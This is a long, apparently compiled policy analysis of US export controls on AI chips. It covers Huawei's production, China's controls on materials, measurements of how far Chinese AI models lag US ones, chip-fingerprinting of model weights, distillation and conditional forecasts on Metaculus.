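It is less clear how much of Huawei's revenue depends on the controls. Adamson and colleagues argue that allowing more American sales would hardly reduce Huawei's sales, because it can't make enough chips to meet demand. If so, the controls add little to the number of chips it sells now, though they may let it charge more. They probably helped Huawei more in earlier years, when customers able to buy Nvidia's best chips would have had little reason to accept Huawei's unfamiliar software. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

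If Huawei spent 18% of its $12 billion in AI chip revenue on research, as American chip firms do on average, it would spend only about $2.2 billion a year, while Nvidia spent $7.1 billion in one quarter. But Huawei also has money from its other businesses, and Chinese chipmakers get state funding. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022, and that a state fund put $2 billion into CXMT. Chinese chipmakers seem to have more trouble getting machines and memory than money.

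Chinese companies don't gain all the sales that American companies lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) presents the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's model of a complete break in chip trade. In the model, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American companies lose in the first year, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion. The model covers all kinds of chips, though. US rules also stop most foreign suppliers from selling advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese designers would probably gain a larger share of those sales.

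The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Chinese chips will catch up in quality. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that, without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will stay about this far behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package and connect thousands of chips in one system, but Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. Huawei's first Ascend chip with about the computing power of Nvidia's B200 is due in late 2028, four years after the B200.

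In the longer run, Huawei's best chance may be a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. Huawei reports fitting 54% more transistors into the same area of a 2026 phone chip, but it doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. US export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. Huawei would probably be working on stacking anyway, as Nvidia is, but the controls have given Huawei a much stronger reason to.

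Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set that goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, and Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) puts investment since then at more than $150 billion. China succeeded mostly in lower-value work such as packaging. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls.

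The controls may still have made a difference despite that history. American Affairs argues that chips were unlike China's other industries, because Chinese chip factories had to compete with the best in the world and were reluctant to use inferior local machines. The October 2022 controls gave local toolmakers the customers they had lacked. This is the most persuasive version of the argument that the controls backfired, since government plans can exist for years before companies follow them. But it applies more to limits on machines than to limits on Nvidia's sales, and after 2022 Chinese factories were still importing about 90 immersion machines a year. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) concludes that restrictions strengthened China's resolve and that full self-sufficiency is unlikely soon.

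The controls have probably made Chinese companies try harder while leaving them with worse tools. On present evidence, the loss of tools and memory matters more than the extra effort, at least until around 2030. After that, the outcome depends heavily on whether ASML keeps selling immersion lithography machines to China.

### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia imports

Beijing at first discouraged purchases of the H20, and by late 2025 it had banned them. Regulators also banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. McGuire called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, since China was too short of computing power to turn chips away.

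Beijing later refused most H200s, which are much stronger chips. This is evidence against McGuire's explanation, though Feith notes that some officials may have been holding out for Blackwells. Chinese companies were also getting better chips than the H200 through smuggling and foreign data centres, so Beijing gave up less by refusing it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as keeping access to American chips while building up its own. Blocking imports but letting companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia fits that description well.

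Beijing's policy weakens the claim that US limits drive Chinese buyers to Huawei. Even if the United States lifted its limits, Beijing could still reserve part of the market for local chips, and Adamson and colleagues expect it to. But if Beijing's policy is partly a response to past US limits, lifting them now wouldn't undo that effect.

The November 2026 rule closes off rented computing power, so China has more to lose by refusing imported chips. If Beijing now lets in the H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong, that would suggest it could refuse them only while Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power.

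### Exposure to supply shocks

The limits could also lead to a wider break in the chip trade, which would hurt both the United States and China. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to model a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and a decoupling of chip supply chains.

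The tables are useful because most chips reach their final users inside other products. Suppose a carmaker buys $300 of chips for each car and also buys a dashboard system that contains another $400 of chips. The carmaker's own chip purchases show $300, but each car depends on $700. The dashboard's other parts may contain chips too, so the calculation has to follow every stage of production. The standard equation is

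x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d.

Here x lists each industry's output, d is what final customers buy, I is the identity matrix, and A shows how much of each input an industry needs per dollar of output. Solving for x adds up all the stages of production at once. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, maps such dependencies with data that separate chips from the rest of the electronics industry.

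The standard method assumes that factories can't use fewer chips, replace one kind with another or draw on stocks. Companies can do all of these things given time, so the method overstates the damage from a long shortage. It can understate the damage from a sudden one because it weights inputs by price, and a missing $1 chip can stop a factory from finishing a $30,000 car. The tables also combine many kinds of chips, so they are of little use for estimating the effects of a ban on AI chips alone.

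China's greater exposure is plausible because it assembles much of the world's electronics. *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026) reports that AI and technology goods made up a third of China's exports by August 2026 and that technology products had recently made up 37% of its imports. If chip supplies stopped, Chinese factories would lose work, but customers elsewhere would lose the products those factories make. A ratio of 2.7 therefore doesn't mean that the United States could cut off chips without much harm to itself.

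In Long's model, American chip companies lose sales and Chinese ones gain. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result because Long counts what chip sellers lose, while Epoch AI measures how much each economy depends on having chips.

### China's restrictions on materials

China has its own controls on materials that chip supply chains need. *Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment* describes how they grew:

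- From August 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and later antimony.
- In December 2024 it banned exports of these materials to the United States. The ban came a day after the US memory controls.
- In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths, metals that go into magnets for motors and precision machines.
- In October 2025 it added equipment and technology for processing rare earths, and claimed control over some foreign products made with them.

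The chip rules didn't cause all of these restrictions. Those of April 2025, for example, followed President Trump's tariffs.

Restricting rare earths lets Beijing put pressure on other countries at much less risk to itself than restricting products such as batteries would, according to Trivium China's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*. Export licences also give Chinese officials information about foreign supply chains, because applicants have to explain who will use the materials. A chip company that needs these metals therefore faces delays and has to reveal more about its business even when Beijing approves the sale.

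So far the clearest harm to the United States has been the concessions it has made to China. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart shipments of rare earths and magnets. Feith says the administration shelved its rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Shelving the rule spared Applied Materials the loss of revenue it had forecast, but it also let listed Chinese companies keep buying through their subsidiaries. Estimates of how US limits affect Chinese chipmaking should allow for retaliation, because the threat of it can weaken a rule before the rule has any effect.

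Beijing may gain further leverage from older kinds of chips, which China can make in large numbers with the machines it already has. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the US government commission USCC, warns that Chinese overproduction could drive other manufacturers out of business and leave the world reliant on China for chips that most electronics need.

China has suspended most of its mineral restrictions. The United States has extended its trade truce with China to 10 January 2027, and Beijing has extended its export waivers for rare earths and other critical minerals. Beijing has also shelved, but not abolished, a rule that could restrict products containing Chinese materials anywhere in the world.

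## Evidence from Chinese AI models

Chip counts measure how much computing power Chinese developers have, but the US government cares more about what they build with it. The usual test is the capability lag, which is how long the best Chinese models take to match the measured ability of the best US models. In late 2026 it was about six to seven months. Some people take this short lag as proof that the US limits failed, while others think it would have been shorter without them.

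### Measuring the lag

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The lag is the time between a US model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. The table shows this lag for four US models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

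| US model | Score | Release date | Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (139.3) | 4.3 months |
| OpenAI o1 | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Alibaba Qwen3, July 2025 version (145.3) | 7.2 months |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 March 2025 | The same Qwen3 | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 (144.6) still short on 1 December | |

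Since 2023 the top model on the index has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The lag varies partly because developers release major models only a few times a year. Qwen3, for example, passed two US scores on the same day, one seven months old and the other less than four.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for that Qwen3 model runs from 141.9 to 148.4, a width of 6.5 points. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 6.5 points is worth

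6.5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 5.6 months,

which is nearly as long as the lag itself. The seven-month average is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

A gap measured in points can also imply a different lag from one measured in months. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months and 8 points. Closed models had reached the open models' current score four months earlier, but at 14 points a year, open models would need about seven months to reach the closed models' current score. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but comparing open models with closed ones is slightly different from comparing China with the United States.

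An Epoch AI report cited by Tom's Hardware puts GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, as of late 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could grow to nine months because US companies have released stronger models and made their models harder to copy.

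The US government has its own test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

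CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a 460-point gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task should be 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

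### How the choice of test changes the lag

V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. Some of CAISI's results show why the two estimates differ.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
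| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The models look close on the first three benchmarks and far apart on the last three. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark more easily than for a private one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American companies do this too, so the practice doesn't always favor Chinese models, but a developer that is behind has more reason to do it.

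CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard. But it gives equal weight to five fields, and a different weighting would change the estimated lag. CAISI also belongs to the same department as the office that runs the export controls. The Decoder, a technology news site, says CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one.

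Claims that the gap has almost disappeared are usually based on percentage differences in scores. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on the LiveBench test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. A 3% difference in score doesn't mean that China is almost level, because scores can also be close when a test is too easy. In CAISI's mathematics test, the difference was 3 points because both models scored near the maximum.

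The research company Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in its index between August and late November 2026, so the 3-point gap between Chinese and American models in August isn't comparable with the 18-point gap in November. In August, Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, Tom's Hardware reports.

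How far Chinese models seem to lag American ones can depend heavily on when they are compared. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models in a coding comparison reported by Axios (*China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In Moonshot's own tests, it outperformed Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Two months after its release, it had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as American companies released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

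Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best US models at hacking. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, a joint project of the British and American testing institutes, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best US models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

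Chinese models have still gained ground on hacking tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the British institute's estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on these tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these measures compare only models that outsiders can test. Suppose an American company keeps a finished model to itself for four months before release, and a Chinese company waits one month. A seven-month lag between release dates would then mean a ten-month lag between completion dates. Chinese companies sometimes delay releases too. Zhipu, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities.

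### Computing power used in training

Differences in training compute are far larger than one might expect from the lag. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some leading models, in trillions of trillions (10^24).

| Model | Country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
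| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

By these estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI used about 120 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. In the table, Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite using more than seven times as much computing power, so training compute doesn't determine performance.

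Training estimates leave out most of the work of developing a model. According to figures in TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*, DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or about 57 days of continuous work on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. This figure covers only the chip time for that model, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the purchase of the chips, though it became famous as the price of catching up with America.

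Those other uses of compute matter more now. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then teach it particular skills (post-training). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while pre-training will have fallen from 67% to 7%. A developer with few chips may therefore manage one large pre-training run but struggle to do everything that comes after it.

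Total spending differs just as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, put together. Export controls aren't the only reason for the gap. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably buy fewer chips than the US companies even without the controls.

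### The chips behind the models

Developers rarely say which chips they used, especially if US rules restrict those chips. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to find out from the models.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains how a model's files can point to the chip used to train it. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, dividing the job among parallel workers on the chip. The chip's design determines how many workers there are. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of these numbers but not all of them. For example, the numbers for symbols that never appear in the training data stay the same. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting points and chip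 layouts for the ones that reproduce the unchanged numbers.

The method gives the expected answer for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek reported using H800s, a version of the H100, and an H100 reproduced the model's surviving numbers. For the newer V4-Flash, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers that DePue tested, and the H100 failed. The table gives the results for newer models, with details from Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

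| Developer | Model | Chips that fit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | Blackwell (B200 or B300) |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
| MiniMax | M3 | Blackwell (B200 or B300) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest models tested | Hopper, the older generation |

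Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports training its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on AI chips it developed itself.

An AMD chip with about half its processing units switched off could also produce the pattern found in five of the six Blackwell models. That would be an odd way to use an expensive chip, so Blackwell is the more likely explanation. A bigger limitation is that the pattern shows only which type of chip created the starting numbers. A developer could do the rest of the training on other chips.

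The pattern also can't show where the chip was. *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) points out that the companies may have rented Blackwells in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia could sell them. DeepSeek is also alleged to have used smuggled chips. *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* (The Decoder, December 2025), citing The Information, described dealers taking servers apart in Southeast Asia and rebuilding them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

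Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek is moving its V5 model to Huawei's chips and aims to finish it in 2027. If V5 keeps pace with American models, it will be much better evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than V4, whose development probably began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Paused subscriptions and late models

*China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that Moonshot nearly reached the limit of its servers soon after releasing Kimi K3 and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity. This shows that Moonshot was short of computing power, but companies unaffected by the US controls can also underestimate demand for a popular product. A failed attempt by Moonshot to buy more chips would be stronger evidence that the controls had an effect. TechRadar notes that DeepSeek also paused new sign-ups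 in January 2025, but after a cyberattack.

The delays at Zhipu and Tencent after the November rule are more directly related to chips, but it is too early to tell how long they will last.

Qian reports that limited computing power also gives researchers at Chinese companies less freedom to try new ideas, which makes it harder for these companies to recruit people from American ones. Pay is another obstacle, since salaries at Chinese companies are about an eighth of those at leading US developers.

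### Studies with a comparison group

To separate the effect of the controls from everything else that happened in AI, researchers need to compare China with a group that the controls didn't affect. The usual method, difference-in-differences, measures how much each group changed after a rule and subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's. This gives the rule's effect if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

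Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, apply this design to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often users copied AI projects to work on them, which GitHub calls forking, in the five weeks before and after four US policy events. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of each language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 among developers they associate with China and 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. The difference is

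0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week.

They also compare language-model projects with other software, to remove anything that changed Chinese programming in general.

The result is consistent with new restrictions pushing Chinese developers towards open models, but several features of the study make it weak evidence. Jin and colleagues infer a user's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning on the US east coast.

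The timing of the events is also a problem. Jin and colleagues measure changes from the week before each event. For the rule of 7 October 2022, that week was China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were off work, so some increase was likely even without the rule. The comparison with other software corrects for this only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally. DeepSeek also published V3 three weeks after the December 2024 rule, which could itself have increased interest in language models.

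The study also counts research papers about using less computing power. After the 2022 controls, China's output of such papers grew relative to America's. But the study compares the number of these papers rather than their share of each country's AI papers, so the gap could widen just because Chinese AI research grew faster overall. Suppose each country started with 1,000 efficiency papers, and then its total number of AI papers doubled in China and grew by half in America. If the share about efficiency stayed the same in both countries, China would have 2,000 such papers and America 1,500.

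Neither forks nor papers measure how good Chinese models are. Studying the lag itself is harder. China is a single case, and the rules changed almost every year, so the period after one rule is also the period before the next. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first controls and changed AI spending everywhere. The United States is a poor comparison group because American companies can buy chips that the rules keep from Chinese ones. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag begin in 2023, so they don't cover the period before the controls.

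Comparing Chinese companies with each other may work better, since some get restricted chips and others don't. In DePue's results, Zhipu's newest tested model has the Hopper pattern and Moonshot's models have the Blackwell pattern. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied on the Artificial Analysis index in August. If Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on Hoppers as well, newer chips gave Moonshot no obvious advantage on that test. But two companies are far too few to support a conclusion, and they also differ in staff, money and number of chips.

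### Copying from US models

A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips by copying from a better model. CNAS (2026) describes this method, called distillation, in which the developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but American companies object when competitors do it to theirs.

Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of using such exchanges to extract abilities from American models, a practice called distillation. Several of China's leading developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

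80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, and another, from the Institute for Progress, that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. It puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. These numbers fit a simple rule in which each doubling of the US advantage adds 3.25 months to the lag:

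lag = 3.25 × log₂(US computing power ÷ Chinese computing power).

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or 13 months. With four times as many chips, China would face a ratio of 4, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. This matches the measured lag, but the estimate for distillation may just be the amount needed to get from 13 months to 6.5. In that case, it would also include the effects of better methods and skilled researchers.

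Kimi K3's uneven results are some independent evidence of copying. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so much worse at hacking than in general tests. American companies' public models have safeguards that block hacking requests, so anyone copying from them would get few examples of successful attacks. Moonshot may also just have put less effort into hacking.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, makes it harder to judge the effect of the government's November 2026 limits on rented computing power. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, a month before the limits. If Chinese models fall further behind US models in 2027, either change could be the reason.

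### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more efficient?

Many people argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to get more out of less computing power. DeepSeek V3 is the best-known example. DeepSeek had to work around the H800's slower connections between chips, and TechRadar credits the H800's limits with forcing the company's engineers to innovate. Epoch AI's table adds evidence from beyond DeepSeek, showing that by late 2025 Moonshot had far surpassed GPT-4's score with a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

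Chinese models can also be cheap to run. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. This advantage is modest and applies only to models well below the best.

American developers have also become more efficient. Seven months after DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same with about the same amount of training compute. A company with plenty of chips still wants to get more out of each one, and it can learn from DeepSeek's papers. If a new method doubles what everyone can do with a chip, a company with 16 times as many chips keeps its advantage.

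Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model is harder to explain this way. It scored 5.6 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with slightly less training compute. Alibaba may have had better methods, or OpenAI may have kept its best ones for its closed models. Distillation could also account for some of the difference, since estimates of training compute don't include the compute an American company used to train the model that supplied the answers.

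Scarcity probably made Chinese developers look harder for ways to use less computing power, but they still used more powerful chips when they could get them. Moonshot apparently used Blackwells to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

The case that the controls led Chinese developers to release open models is weaker. Jin and colleagues trace China's support for open collaboration to a 2015 government strategy, and the country's 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source software. Both came before the 2022 controls. The controls may have made open models more appealing, since a developer with too few servers can let customers run the model on their own. But giving models away also helps a little-known company find users, and OpenAI has released open models without facing limits on its chips.

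### What a small lag means

Chinese developers smuggle chips, paying well above the normal price, and also rent chips abroad. If the controls had no effect, these developers should have about as much computing power as they can afford and no reason to do either. Critics still take the small lag as a sign that the controls failed, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reports analysts' view that Kimi K3 underscored the limits of US chip controls.

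The critics have a better argument if the controls were meant to keep certain abilities out of China altogether. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If that ability is dangerous, a delay of a few months behind the US may not prevent harm, so the controls can slow China down and still fail at that aim.

Supporters of the controls reply that the lag would have been smaller without them. As they would expect, Chinese developers use much less computing power and switch to restricted chips when they can get them. The rule of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. By the end of 2025 China had between 45% and 68% of the computing power it might have had without US limits, assuming a middle estimate of smuggling. Without the limits, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to between 7 and 11 times, and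 the predicted lag from 13 months to between 9 and 11. The controls would therefore account for two to four months of the lag, or one to two if copying always halves it. These figures are only an illustration, because the estimate of lost computing power leaves out rented chips and the rule is very simple.

Another explanation is that the controls take years to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and The Decoder reports that the company probably has a stock of even older A100s. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow as those chips age, but so far it hasn't grown steadily, and in hacking it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Supporters of this explanation can say that smuggled and rented Blackwells replaced the old stock, which is plausible but makes the explanation hard to disprove. The November rule is a fairer test because it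 targets the most important legal source of new chips. Models whose developers lose that access should start to fall behind in 2027.

The controls might also affect a company's best model less than the rest of its work. A company can reserve its best chips for one important training run and cut back on experiments, smaller models and service to customers. Its lag on popular benchmarks would then stay short, but it would do worse on less common tasks and run out of servers when a product succeeds. Kimi K3 fits this description closely. CAISI's results for DeepSeek also fit it, with near-equal scores in mathematics and large gaps elsewhere, although distillation would produce a similar pattern.

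The controls haven't stopped ByteDance, a large Chinese company, from running AI for a mass market. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. ChatGPT has more than twice that many users each week, but it is available in many more countries. A smaller company such as Moonshot has fewer chips to spare when demand jumps.

The evidence fits a modest delay in China's best models better than no effect or a decisive one. The controls may have done more to limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run, but companies don't publish that number, and the evidence comes mostly from researchers' accounts of their work.

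## Conditional forecasts and prediction markets

Studies of past restrictions have to estimate what would have happened without them. A conditional forecast is made in advance and gives one estimate of the outcome if a restriction happens and another if it doesn't. In February 2024 Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, asked what Nvidia would be worth at the end of the year if the United States restricted Chinese developers' access to cloud computing, and what the company would be worth without such a restriction.

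### The question about Nvidia's value

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Metaculus users instead state their probabilities directly, and the site publishes a community forecast, the median of those probabilities with more weight on recent ones.

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how the site links a "parent" question about an event to a "child" question about an outcome. Users answer the child question once for each possible answer to the parent. In the site's example, users estimated a 56% chance that Alphabet's value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus later allowed child questions about quantities, for which users enter a probability distribution for each answer to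 the parent.

In the parent question in the Nvidia case, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), 48 people forecast whether this would happen before 2025. The Metaculus community put the probability at 15% when 38 people had taken part, and at 1% by the end. The US imposed no such restriction in that time, so the question resolved No.

Metaculus' *US Restricts China's Cloud Compute Access?* (2024) gives a median community forecast of $3.413 trillion for Nvidia's value, with the middle half of the distribution between $3.024 trillion and $3.735 trillion. Nvidia ended the year at $3.288 trillion, inside that range and about 4% below the median.

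These figures have no branch label, but they must belong to the branch without a restriction, because Metaculus gives results and scores only to a branch whose condition came true, and this one has both. The $3.413 trillion is therefore what forecasters expected Nvidia to be worth if the government did not restrict cloud access.

It is tempting to work out the missing forecast from the others. If V is the average forecast of Nvidia's value and p is the probability of a restriction, then

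V = p × V(restriction) + (1 − p) × V(no restriction).

Metaculus' *What will NVIDIA's market capitalization be on the last day*, the plain version of the question, had a median of $3.227 trillion at one point. With p at 1%, the equation gives

V(restriction) = (3.227 − 0.99 × 3.413) ÷ 0.01 = −$15.2 trillion,

which is impossible. The forecasts probably date from different times, and the equation holds for averages, not medians. Even with matching averages, dividing by 1% would turn a $10 billion error into a $1 trillion one.

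The government did restrict remote access in November 2026, almost two years after the question closed. It is unclear whether that rule would have counted, because the parent question asked about "US cloud compute" and the rule covers American cloud providers only for their data centres abroad.

### How annulment affects forecasters

When the parent question resolves No, Metaculus annuls the restriction branch and scores nobody on it. This is fair, since nobody knows what Nvidia would have been worth with a restriction, but it means the forecast most relevant to policy was never tested.

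Annulment doesn't give forecasters a reason to lie. A common way to score them is with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which earns them the highest expected score if they report what they believe. In a conditional question, the expected score for the restriction branch is

p × (expected score if there is a restriction).

Multiplying by p makes the whole score smaller but doesn't change which forecast earns the most.

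Forecasters have less reason to work on a conditional forecast when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a week of research would improve a forecaster's score by 20 points on a forecast that is scored only if a restriction is imposed. If the chance of a restriction is 15%, the expected gain is 3 points. At 1%, it is 0.2 points, and the forecaster would do better to work on something else. Forecasts that depend on an unlikely event may therefore be little more than first guesses.

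The community scored 32.1 points against a baseline that treats all values as equally likely and 21.2 against individual users. Both scores are positive, so it forecast Nvidia's value reasonably well in a year without a restriction. This is weak evidence of how well it can forecast the effects of policy, because that requires knowing who would have rented the chips and whether other buyers would have taken them.

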